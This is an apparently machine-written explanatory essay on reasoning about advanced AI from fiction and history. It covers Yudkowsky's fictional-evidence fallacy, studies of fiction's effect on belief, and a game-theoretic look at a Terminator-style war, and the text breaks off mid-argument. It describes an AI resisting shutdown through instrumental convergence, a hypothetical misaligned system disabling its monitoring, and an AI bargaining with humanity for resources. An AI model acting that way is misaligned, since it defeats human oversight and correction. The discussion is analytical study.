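# Reasoning about advanced AI from fiction and from history: when precedents mislead

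## What the fallacy is, and when a story or a past event counts as evidence

Generalization from fictional evidence is the error of drawing conclusions about the real world from events that an author invented for a story. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. He reports that when he tried to talk about advanced AI, more than half the time people first responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. In the *Terminator* films, a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends robots after the survivors. In *The Matrix*, machines keep people in capsules and feed their minds a simulated world. When asked what a very capable machine would do, people cite these stories much as they would cite the 1929 crash in a discussion of banks, even though hardly anyone thinks the stories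 happened.

According to the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, Yudkowsky first used the phrase in a talk in 2003. The evidence for that date is thin, because the wiki entry dates from 2009 and its edit log shows that an editor added the talk only in November 2021. The phrase was certainly in use by August 2006, when Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, called the error a mix of anchoring and availability. Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Anchoring means starting from whatever figure or picture is at hand and adjusting too little. In the classic demonstration of anchoring, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the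 number it stopped at, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that saw a 10 and 45 percent in the group that saw a 65.

Yudkowsky made the full argument in his October 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. The essay makes several points, some stronger than others.

### Why a story is a poor forecast

Storytellers pick futures that people will pay to hear about. Yudkowsky takes this point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made it five years earlier in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly dies out, with no warning and nobody to take its place. Such an ending may be far more probable than one in which heroes defeat an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch, so studios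 seldom make it. If people's sense of what is "realistic" comes partly from films and novels, they will overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories, a tendency Bostrom named the good-story bias.

Bostrom offered the idea as a supposition and did not measure it, and in the same passage he calls the data on how people misjudge risks ambiguous. His remedy was to give more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones. He thought this correction might well raise the estimated probability of existential disaster overall, because people currently leave out the dangers that fit badly into a plot.

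Yudkowsky thinks that subtracting the drama from a story and keeping the rest fails too, because an author cannot write a probability distribution into a plot. In his parody of the attempt, a space adventurer creeps through an alien ship holding a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent, a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45 percent, and something else with the last 5 percent. Nobody could read a whole novel like this, so the author has to commit to one weapon, one corridor and one outcome, even if the characters don't know what comes next.

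One reader commented on the essay that chance can steer a story, and described trying to write one using the rules of a role-playing game. Yudkowsky replied that how the author arrives at the plot makes no difference. A stock market analyst has to be able to say that the market has a 60 percent chance of rising and a 40 percent chance of falling. An analyst who rolls a ten-sided die, gets a seven and announces a fall may have sampled from exactly the right distribution, but the audience hears only that the market will fall and doesn't learn the probabilities.

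Each uncertain detail also makes the whole story less likely. If a plot needs ten independent events and each is 80 percent likely, the whole plot has a chance of about 11 percent. Viewers do not notice how the probabilities multiply, because they see the ten events as a single story.

### How much a film should change anybody's mind

The standard tool for weighing evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. The odds one should give the claim after the observation are the odds one gave it before, multiplied by this ratio.

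new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Films often show robot uprisings because uprisings sell tickets, so the chance of such films might be 90 percent whether or not a real uprising is coming. The ratio of the two chances is then 90 to 90, or 1. Somebody who began by giving an uprising odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10 percent, should therefore keep the same odds after considering the films.

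A laboratory test for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, is less exciting than a film but can provide much stronger evidence. As an illustration, suppose a misaligned system would disable its own monitoring in 40 of 100 runs, and an aligned system would do so by mistake in 5 of 100. A single run in which the system disables its monitoring then has a likelihood ratio of 8. It raises the odds that the system is misaligned from 1:9 to 8:9, or from a probability of 10 percent to about 47 percent.

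Because the likelihood ratio is 1, the films are not evidence for or against an uprising, and resembling a film is no reason to dismiss the fear of one.

Yudkowsky's most technical argument is about an earlier stage, when people decide which possibilities to consider at all. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. A "100-bit proposition" is so specific that it takes a hundred yes-or-no answers to single it out from its alternatives, and he treats the claim that AIs will put people into capsules as one of these. Its odds start at about 1 to 2^100, or very roughly 1 to 10^30, and then change as follows.

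| Bits of evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2^100 | practically zero |
| 90 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 98 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 105 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

With 98 bits of evidence, two short of the 100 needed for even odds, the odds are 1 to 4. Seven more bits multiply them by 128, to 32 to 1. So 98 of the 105 bits are needed to make the capsules worth considering seriously, and only seven to get from there to near-certainty. Anyone who opens the discussion with "*The Matrix*: yes or no?" is acting as if the first 98 bits had already been gathered, but the idea came from film-makers, who didn't choose it for its likelihood.

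The figure of 100 is illustrative, since nobody has counted the bits in *The Matrix*, but the argument holds as long as the number is large, which it will be for any detailed scenario. According to Yudkowsky, asking the question skips the slow work of separating what one can predict from what one cannot, widening margins of error, deciding which questions matter, and leaving room for surprises.

### The frame and the Borg

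A person can give the *Terminator* story a probability of one in a thousand and still think about AI only in its terms. Yudkowsky compares the effect to a negotiation in which one side sets the terms of debate. Once *The Matrix* is the starting point, people discuss armies, who will win, and who ought to. They stop asking how many different kinds of mind the label "AI" could cover, or how far the outcome depends on how people build the first systems. They rarely consider that someone might act beforehand to prevent the war. He noticed that journalists never told him the future would be like *2001*. They asked whether it would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, which he likens to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes.

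This seems to be his most useful point in practice, because correcting probabilities cannot fix the problem. It is also the point that most needs data. In 2007 Yudkowsky reasoned from laboratory results on much weaker stimuli that if glimpsing a single word can shift people's estimates, a two-hour film should shift them further. That is a guess about the size of the effect, and it should be tested with experiments on readers and viewers.

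Lastly, fiction can lead people to form categories from things that no one has observed. Someone who has seen three zebras forms the category "zebra" and expects the fourth to be fast and good to eat. This ordinary learning works because the three zebras were real. Viewers of *Star Trek* form a category in the same way when they see several Borg, a cold collective of beings with machine parts in their bodies. But no one has observed a real Borg, so the category contains only what scriptwriters and costume designers put there. When an engineer later describes a device that links brains to computers, these viewers ask whether the future will contain Borg, rather than asking how anyone could know that such a link makes people less kind.

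### An error about evidence

Yudkowsky called this a "logical" fallacy, which is slightly misleading. A fallacy of formal logic is an argument whose form is faulty whatever sentences one puts into it, such as "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; therefore it rained." The reasoning about the Borg, "All the members of this group that we have seen were hostile, so the next one probably will be," has the same form as the reasoning about zebras, and people rely on that form all the time. The mistake is counting the fictional Borg as cases we have seen.

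MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, took a summary from the LessWrong wiki that describes fiction as a data set that does not represent the real world. This understates the problem, at least where no real case exists. A pollster who reached too many pensioners can reweight the sample because it still includes some real voters, but a viewer of *The Terminator* has no observations of Skynet to reweight.

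Yudkowsky draws this distinction himself in his 2006 chapter, where he criticises the common practice of asking experts for a best guess first and for upper and lower bounds afterwards, so that the guess anchors the bounds. He says that such mistakes are "not logical flaws" but conditions in which people easily go wrong. That description fits his fallacy better than its own name does. Checking the form of an argument will therefore not expose the error; one has to ask where the cases came from. The conclusion may also be true. Someone who fears AI because of Skynet has a bad reason, but showing that the reason is bad does not settle whether AI is dangerous.

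### What a story can still contribute

Yudkowsky grants that fiction is some evidence of what its author thinks, since some authors have thought about technology for decades. He illustrates the point with a mistake of his own. Someone had remarked that the novelist Vernor Vinge did not seem to expect brain-computer links to add much to intelligence, citing Tunç Blumenthal, who is the most advanced of the travellers in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* but does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. He concluded that one may say instead that Vinge chose to depict Tunç as crippled, for reasons that may or may not reflect Vinge's best forecast.

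That sentence is about a real event, a novelist's decision, so it has a likelihood ratio. The ratio is probably close to 1, because a novelist has a good reason to limit an all-powerful character whatever he believes about brain implants. If Vinge had a 70 percent chance of doing so when he thought the implants weak, and a 50 percent chance when he thought them strong, the ratio would be 1.4. Even that would be evidence only of Vinge's opinion, and asking him would have been a better way to learn it.

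People also tend to inflate the record of such authors. A commenter under the essay lists the successes people remember: Jules Verne's fairly accurate travel time to the Moon, Arthur C. Clarke's geostationary satellites, and John Brunner's computer worms. But science fiction also includes space pirates who have robot servants and still navigate by slide rule. Any estimate of how well the genre predicts has to count the failed predictions too.

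One commenter on *Learning from counterfactuals*, a 2020 LessWrong post, goes further and sees no reason to treat fictional evidence differently from real evidence, as long as we don't confuse what each is about. That condition removes most of the disagreement. *The Terminator* is excellent evidence about what James Cameron wrote and what audiences in the 1980s paid to see, and the problem arises only when someone treats it as evidence about machines.

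Another defence of fiction is that a novel can give its reader insight even though it gives little evidence. Wei Dai (2010) made this reply to Yudkowsky in *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight*. By insight he mainly means a hypothesis that the reader had never considered and that deserves more than a negligible probability. A perfect reasoner, who had already drawn every consequence of everything it knew, would have no use for insight, but people overlook possibilities and can discover them through stories.

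A story used in this way is a thought experiment. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to harm a human or, by doing nothing, to let a human come to harm. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay describes realizing that a machine that took the second half literally would have to lock everyone in a padded cell, because people rock-climb, eat ice cream and have children, all of which can hurt them. This is sound reasoning about badly drafted rules, and it doesn't depend on anything that happens in Asimov's plots. A fair test for any use of fiction is whether an argument remains without the story.

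The padded-cell example shows only that a rule written to protect people could imprison them. It does not show how often engineers would write such a rule, whether a machine would read it literally, or whether anyone would notice in time. Yudkowsky warns of a related error he calls arguing from imaginary evidence, as when someone says that you would find a pot of gold if you went to the end of the rainbow, and that this proves their point. People make the same error with a thought experiment when they count its imagined result as confirmation.

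Wei Dai's defence is in some tension with the argument about bits. If most of the work lies in finding the right hypothesis, a novelist who suggests one would seem to have done most of the work already. One commenter on Wei Dai's post argues roughly this, saying that a hypothesis someone thought of is better than one drawn at random because that person probably did some thinking first. But with 2^100 alternatives, a hypothesis can be much better than a random draw and still be very unlikely to be right. Another commenter there gives a better answer, which is that a storyteller asks which barely plausible setting would entertain, while an analyst asks what could happen. The storyteller's question produced *The Terminator*, and the analyst's produced the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that destroys everything of value because its only goal is to make more paperclips. Both are inventions,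 but the paperclip maximizer's inventors designed it to isolate one premise, that a system can be very capable and have a worthless goal, and left out whatever did not bear on that.

Reading about many futures also has a different effect from reading about one. A commenter under the essay observes that people who read no science fiction tend to imagine the future as the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks, since they know of no other scenario. Finn (2025), in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, recommends speculative fiction for policy debates partly because it gives engineers and philosophers something they can discuss together. *Looking Beyond the Ghost Scenario*, a response in Issues, highlights his rule that two or three futures are better than one. Planners always hold some picture of the future, often without noticing it (the "ghost scenario" of the title),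 and comparing several helps them see their own. Reading many novels can widen the list of possibilities without showing how probable each one is, because the novels went through the same filter as the films.

The behavioural scientists Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) want to turn imagined scenarios into observations. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, they propose to simulate a technology that does not exist yet, put people of today into the simulation and measure what they do. An example of their own, given in Nautilus' *How Science Fiction Can Save Us*, is the Moral Machine, a website that asked millions of people how a self-driving car should act in split-second dilemmas. The answers are data about human preferences, but they don't show whether such a car will ever face the dilemma.

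### When a past event counts

A historical event proves that events of its kind are possible, which no film can do. To support a forecast, it has to meet two further conditions.

The first is that no person or process selected the cases by their outcomes. Bostrom gives an extreme example of such selection. Life on Earth has survived for a very long time, but that isn't evidence that life is tough. Even if life died out early on most planets like this one, observers would still find themselves on one of the lucky planets, with a long record of survival behind them. We would see the same record whether life is tough or Earth was lucky, so its likelihood ratio for this question is 1, as it was for the films.

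Milder versions of the fallacy are common. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, there were warning signs, which look decisive in hindsight, about its O-rings, the rubber seals that failed in the cold. To find out how well such a sign predicts a disaster, one needs every warning that seemed equally serious at the time, including the ones that came to nothing. Yudkowsky points out that preventing the accident would have meant attending to all of them. Forecasters call the full set of comparable cases the reference class, and the share of those cases that ended in a given way the base rate. The cases that people remember are seldom the full set. Yudkowsky cites a 1979 study by Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, who compared people's errors about causes of death with the coverage in two newspapers and found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89 between the errors and selective reporting.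 The deaths in those papers were all real, so the good-story bias can also mislead people who reason from true stories.

The second condition is that the causes behind the old cases are still at work in the new one. People on flood plains tend to treat the worst recent flood as the worst that can come. When engineers build a dam, floods become rarer and residents take fewer precautions, and the floods that do get through cause so much more damage that the average yearly loss goes up. The record from before the dam was accurate, but it is a poor guide to later losses because the dam changed both the river and how residents prepare. Bostrom makes a similar point about the human species. Humans have lived with asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which is some reason to expect that natural hazards will not wipe them out in the next century or two (though he notes that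 the survivors' problem may weaken even this). That record is not evidence that humans will survive technologies that are new to the planet.

Judging whether the causes match is harder than it sounds, because people who know how a story ended overestimate how likely its causes were to produce that ending. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth gave students an account of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and asked how probable each of four outcomes had been. Four groups were each told that a different outcome was the true one. Each group gave the outcome it had been told was true a markedly higher probability than any other group did. Someone citing a precedent therefore tends to think that the same causes must always lead to the same outcome.

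One safeguard is to write the supposed causes down as a model and see what follows from them. For conflicts the usual tool is game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. It typically treats each party as a rational agent, a decision-maker with consistent preferences that picks whatever option it expects to serve them best. The agent can be a general, a government or a computer program, and its preferences need not be kind or sensible. The political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model of war starts by asking why two sides would fight at all when both lose something by fighting. A film can leave that question unanswered because its plot needs the fight to happen.

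A model of this sort still needs facts about the agents. The AI systems now in wide use are mostly language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers can gather facts about these systems by testing them directly. The training text also includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers, so fiction could influence how an AI behaves even when it is worthless as evidence about AI.

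## What experiments show about fiction's effect on belief

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have run experiments on whether people take beliefs from fiction, and they have looked for three effects. A reader may pick up a false fact from a story, such as the wrong capital of a country. A story may shift an attitude, such as how strongly someone supports banning a weapon. It may also shift a forecast, meaning how probable someone thinks a future event is. Generalization from fictional evidence is mainly a mistake about forecasts, but most of the experiments measured factual beliefs or attitudes.

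### False facts

In an early experiment, published in 1991, Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice found that people who had read false general claims in a story took longer afterwards to reject those claims. In a 1997 follow-up with Daniel Bailis, they gave students at Princeton and Yale a story set at one of the two universities, in which characters made false claims unrelated to either campus. Students tended to accept the claims only if the story was set at the other university. Readers seem to check a story more carefully when they know its setting. This is a little worrying in the case of films about advanced AI, because nobody knows that setting.

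Elizabeth Marsh and her colleagues gave people short stories that mentioned true and false facts, then tested their general knowledge. Readers repeated the false facts, even ones that contradicted common knowledge. They usually remembered that the story had mentioned the fact, but many also came to believe they had known it before reading the story. People also learn true facts from stories. In *Learning facts from fiction*, Marsh, Balota and Roediger tested younger adults, healthy older adults and people with mild dementia, and all three groups answered more questions correctly when a story had included the right answers.

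In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Lisa Fazio tried to stop readers from learning false facts from stories. Warning students that the stories might contain mistakes did not make them rely on the stories any less. Using stories written for twelve-year-olds, which should leave adults plenty of attention for spotting errors, didn't help either. In a third experiment, they asked readers after every sentence whether it contained an error. Readers then repeated fewer false facts, but still repeated some. According to Dreyer's (2013) summary on the blog OnFiction, they repeated 5 percent of the errors they had noticed. In a later study, Fazio and Marsh presented the stories more slowly to give readers time to think, and readers made more errors.

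This is the best-supported of the three effects, but it is also the furthest from Yudkowsky's complaint. Novelists usually get capitals and dates right, so it is sensible for readers to trust them on such facts, and the experimenters exploited that trust. Readers treat the plot differently. *Memory of Fictional Information*, a theoretical paper, describes the ability to keep fact and fiction apart in memory as a basic human capacity, which children begin to practise in pretend play at around twelve months. A viewer who knows that *The Terminator* is invented might still absorb a general assumption behind its plot, for example that any sufficiently clever machine will want to stay switched on. That would resemble absorbing the false facts in the experiments, but nobody seems to have tested it.

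### Attitudes

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock argued in 2000 that a story persuades people by absorbing them. They called this "transportation" and measured it by asking readers questions such as whether they could picture the events and whether their minds had wandered. In their best-known experiments, people read about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were more likely to agree afterwards with beliefs that the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. They also marked fewer passages as ringing false. Whether the story was presented as fact or fiction made little difference.

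This evidence is weakened by the fact that absorption depended mostly on the readers themselves. People who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping, so the belief may have caused the absorption. *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (Hartung, Withers and colleagues, 2017) offers some indirect support for the result about labels. Its 1,742 online readers were told that a short story was based on either true or invented events, and the label did not change how they read. The study measured reading behaviour, though, so it does not show that the two groups believed the story equally.

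Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled the experiments on narrative persuasion in a 2016 meta-analysis. Across 37 studies, exposure to a story had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that matched it. Across 40 studies, the correlation with matching attitudes was 0.19. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3 percent of the variation between people, which is a real but modest effect. Many of the stories were short texts designed to persuade, so the result may not apply to a feature film that people watch for fun.

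Stories don't always persuade better than plain statements. In three experiments reported in *You don't have to tell a story!*, researchers corrected misinformation with either a narrative, which had characters, quotations and some kind of climax, or a dry account of the same facts. The narrative had no special advantage.

Fiction's effect on belief may also grow with time. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported in 2007 that readers agreed more with a story's false claims two weeks after reading it than immediately afterward. Readers were also less certain of their beliefs right after the story, but their certainty had returned two weeks later. Psychologists call this growth in persuasion a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people forget a claim's source, and with it their reason to discount the claim, before they forget the claim itself. If films about AI have a sleeper effect,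 an experiment that questions viewers as they leave the cinema will underestimate how much the films eventually change their beliefs. But Appel and Richter tested only students and used a single story, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

### Priming and availability

Yudkowsky based his guess about films on priming, in which a brief exposure to one thing changes how a person responds to the next. He said it had a "demonstrated strong influence on probability estimates." Psychologists have since tried to repeat many of the famous priming experiments, and whether they succeeded depends on what the original researchers claimed to have changed.

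The simplest kind of priming has held up well: laboratories repeatedly find that people recognize the word "nurse" faster if they have just seen "doctor". Much of the research on how words change behaviour has not. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly down the corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words linked to old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle". Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated this in 2012 with 120 people, using infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found no slowing. In a second experiment they did find it, but only when the people running the sessions expected it. Daniel Kahneman, who had presented this research as settled in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, later wrote that he had placed too much faith in studies with too few participants.

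In the first *Many Labs* project, published in 2014, researchers tried to replicate thirteen effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Anchoring was stronger than in the original studies. Two priming effects did not replicate. A picture of an American flag did not make people more conservative, and a picture of money did not make them more favourable to the existing social system.

Yudkowsky's claim combines findings of very different quality. Glimpsing a word makes related words easier to recognize, and considering a number shifts people's estimates toward it. Neither result implies that a glimpsed word strongly changes what people think will happen, so the argument that a film must have a far greater effect than a word is much weaker.

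Availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, is a better candidate for how a film might shift forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman introduced the idea in 1973. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including R and K, appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, because it is easier to think of words that start with R than of words with R in third place, like "care". Ease of recall is a reasonable guide when examples are easy to remember because they are common, but it misleads when they are easy to remember for another reason, such as spelling or a film's marketing.

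Imagining an event, like remembering one, can make it seem more likely. During the 1976 American presidential campaign, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and each group then rated its imagined outcome as more likely than the other group did. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about a disease said to be spreading on their campus. Students who imagined catching it with easily pictured symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, rated their risk higher, while those who imagined vaguer symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, rated it lower. These experiments were small and old, but they did measure forecasts. They suggest that people will overestimate the likelihood of AI disasters they can easily picture and underestimate the likelihood of others.

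### The killer-robots experiment

Writers on AI often take the influence of films for granted. In *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, Stone (2025) writes that HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, gave the public the idea of uncontrollable machines. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons quoted in ICDS (2018), wonders whether people would fear such weapons at all if James Cameron had not made the *Terminator* films. These weapons would choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and opponents of the ban accuse the campaigners of relying on fears that come from films.

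The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested that accusation in a survey experiment, which they published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and described for the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about their attitudes to autonomous weapons, and varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked everyone which films and series on a list of popular science fiction they had seen. Half answered this before the weapons questions, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half afterwards.

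Neither the phrase "killer robots" nor thinking about the films beforehand had a significant effect on opposition to the weapons in the sample as a whole. The result for the phrase agrees with an earlier survey, in which Carpenter found that support for the ban campaign was the same under its dramatic name and a neutral one. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not leaving the decision to kill to a machine.

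People who had seen a lot of science fiction were the exception. They opposed autonomous weapons more than others did, and still more if the questions about films came first. The general difference is weak evidence that films change beliefs, because people who distrust machines may also enjoy films about dangerous machines. The effect of question order is better evidence, since the researchers controlled the order. It also fits with availability, because a reminder can only bring films to mind if a person has seen them. But the effect appeared in a small subgroup, where chance findings are common, and it would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

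The experiment could not show how the films affect viewers' attitudes, because nobody watched one as part of it and those attitudes may have formed years before the survey. It also measured whether people oppose a weapon, not whether they expect machines to rebel.

Watching science fiction can also go with support for a technology. In a survey of 1,015 Americans, Brewer and Cuddy's *Who thinks we’ll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* found that people who watched more science fiction were more favourable to mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer. This too is only a correlation.

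### Which futures come to mind

Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed a representative sample of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom for the 2019 paper "Scary Robots". They described eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four fearful, and asked people how they felt about each. Only two, AI making life easier and AI extending life, produced more excitement than concern. The survey shows that these stories match hopes and fears people have, but it can't show whether fiction caused the fears, because everyone saw the same stories.

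For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25, excluding anyone who studied science or engineering or worked in IT. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without being prompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it. One student felt influenced by *The Terminator* without having seen it.

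The students could describe bad futures quickly and in detail, often just by naming a film. Their good futures were short and vague, and tended to involve machines doing the washing-up. Yet most put the film-like disasters one or two hundred years away and gave them a low probability, while they considered the modest domestic improvements achievable, so ease of imagination did not decide what they expected. Two found science fiction highly realistic, six found it wholly unrealistic, and the rest thought it exaggerated something true.

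Vicsek and Pinter's interviews with students are some evidence against a simple link between films and forecasts, at least among young, educated people who had time to reflect. They give more support to Yudkowsky's point about framing. When asked for a bad future, the students mostly described uprisings and machine dictatorships, and said less about misinformation or lost jobs, especially in the interviews from before ChatGPT. Students interviewed after its release relied less on films and more on chatbots they had used. A few had reacted against the gloom of the films and become more optimistic about AI. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot.

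### Forecasts about advanced AI

Several recent studies have measured how a text or a talk changes beliefs about AI risk, but they used non-fiction or forecasts rather than films or novels. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans answer questions before and after reading excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks. They report the results as Bayes factors, which are ratios of how likely the data are if reading changed an answer to how likely they are if it didn't.

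| Belief | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | 147,324 to 1 for a change |
| How well testing can make AI safe | about 37 to 1 for a change |
| Whether AI will replace human work | about 7 to 1 for no change |
| Whether humans may lose control of AI | inconclusive |

Readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The result about society is more trustworthy because the researchers asked the same question before and after, but used different questions about testing. A large Bayes factor is strong evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show that the change was large. Results were unclear for the question about losing control, which is the one closest to *The Terminator*.

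In the main part of the study, another 718 people read neutral articles about AI that either described the systems as thinking and deciding or avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference, much as the phrase "killer robots" had made none.

Experts may be harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning and gave each person one of four texts at random. One was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of AI in the near future, and another was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and the vivid scenario shifted them no more than the news article did. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic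 narrativization of events." Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the survey could have missed anything short of a large effect.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is the only one of these studies that collected probability estimates. At a public event at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continues unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. The event consisted of a talk and a two-sided conversation, and changing one's mind after hearing arguments is not a fallacy. The listeners had also chosen to attend, and their starting estimate of 50 percent suggests that many were already worried. People who knew more about the subject beforehand changed their estimates less.

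*The As-If Machine* (2026) found a similar pattern on topics other than AI risk. Its participants used an AI tool to imagine how a distant policy problem could affect their own lives. This changed attitudes to satellites more than attitudes to science funding, possibly because people already had firmer views on funding. Political ideology explained 3.9 percent of the differences in views on funding and 0.7 percent of those on satellites. If stories mainly move people whose views are unsettled, films should affect newcomers to AI more than researchers. The Harvard result and Field's survey both fit this prediction, but they differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

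Researchers have measured attitudes toward advanced AI fairly often, and forecasts about it at least once, after a talk. No published experiment seems to have shown some people a film about an AI uprising and others a film without one, and then asked both groups how probable such an uprising is. In a good experiment of this kind, researchers would ask again some weeks later, in case the effect grows, as Appel and Richter found. They would also ask people to list the ways AI could go wrong before giving them any to rate, because a film could make people think of fewer ways without changing how probable they think each one is.

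## The Terminator: would machines and humans fight a long war?

The second *Terminator* film, from 1991, gives the fullest account of how Skynet's war begins. The American military gives Skynet, a computer network, control of its nuclear weapons. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns quickly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. It fires missiles at Russia, expecting Russia to fire back at the United States, and the exchange kills most of humanity. The survivors fight its robots until 2029. When they are about to win, Skynet sends a robot assassin back in time to prevent their leader's birth. The original 1984 film doesn't mention a shutdown attempt. A soldier from the future says only that Skynet saw all humans as a threat and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them.

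James Cameron got the idea for *The Terminator* from a dream he had while ill in Rome, in which a metal torso holding kitchen knives dragged itself out of an explosion. The dream explains where the robot came from, but it is no reason to expect a long war between machines and humans.

The plot makes three assumptions: a machine becomes self-aware and fears being switched off, it attacks openly, and the war that follows is long and nearly even. People tend to accept or reject these together, but any of them could be true without the others.

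### Does the machine have to be afraid?

The Conversation's *Terminator 2 in 3D reminds us what we've still to learn* suggests that Skynet may have been defending against every attack, as its designers built it to do, rather than acting out of fear.

A machine could resist being switched off without being conscious. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system pursuing it keeps running, keeps its resources and stays free to act. Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2014. Researchers call it instrumental convergence. It describes what a consistent planner would do, so only tests can show how far a given AI system behaves like one. The rest of the plot requires only that the AI can plan and that it pursues something its operators don't want it to have.

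### Why fighting is wasteful

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides could have used. Suppose an AI and humanity dispute something they can divide, such as energy or computing power, with a total value of 1. If they fight, the AI wins all of it with probability p. Whoever wins, the AI loses an amount a through fighting and humanity loses an amount h. On average, war therefore gives the AI p − a and humanity (1 − p) − h.

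Now suppose they make a deal that gives the AI a share x. The AI prefers the deal to war if x is more than p − a. Humanity keeps 1 − x, and prefers the deal if x is less than p + h. Every share between these two limits beats war for both sides:

p − a < x < p + h

If the AI would win with probability 0.7, and war would reduce its expected payoff by 0.10 and humanity's by 0.15, both sides would prefer a deal that gives the AI a share between 0.60 and 0.85. At a share of 0.70, for example, the AI gets more than the 0.60 it could expect from war, and humanity gets 0.30 instead of 0.15. The width of the range is a + h, the sum of the two reductions, so some deal exists whenever fighting causes any loss, even if the two sides dislike each other and share no values.

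The costs in this formula are relative to the value of the prize, so the less a side values winning, the higher its cost for the same expected losses. Skynet's costs look high. A nuclear exchange wrecks the power stations and factories that a computer network depends on, and in the story Skynet has to round up survivors as slave labour. High costs widen the range of possible deals, but nobody in the films proposes one.

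Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. The first is that there is a true probability of victory, even if neither side knows it. The second is that neither side prefers a fifty-fifty chance of the whole prize to a certain half. The third is that the prize can be divided, which looks doubtful for Skynet, since its operators can't compromise by switching off 40 percent of it.

Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes cause many wars, because the parties can make side payments, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families in Sicily apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems, in which one side can't trust the other to keep a deal. Skynet and its operators could avoid a war by drawing lots with the same odds. But the operators could still try to switch Skynet off if they lost the draw, and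 Skynet could still fire its missiles if it lost.

If a deal always exists, a theory of war has to explain why the two sides fail to reach it. According to Fearon, rational parties fail for essentially two reasons.

### When the sides disagree about who would win

Suppose the AI knows that its chance of winning is 0.7, but humanity believes that chance is 0.4. Humanity will then offer the AI at most 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55. The AI will not take less than 0.60, so this information problem leads them to fight, although a deal at 0.70 would have left both better off.

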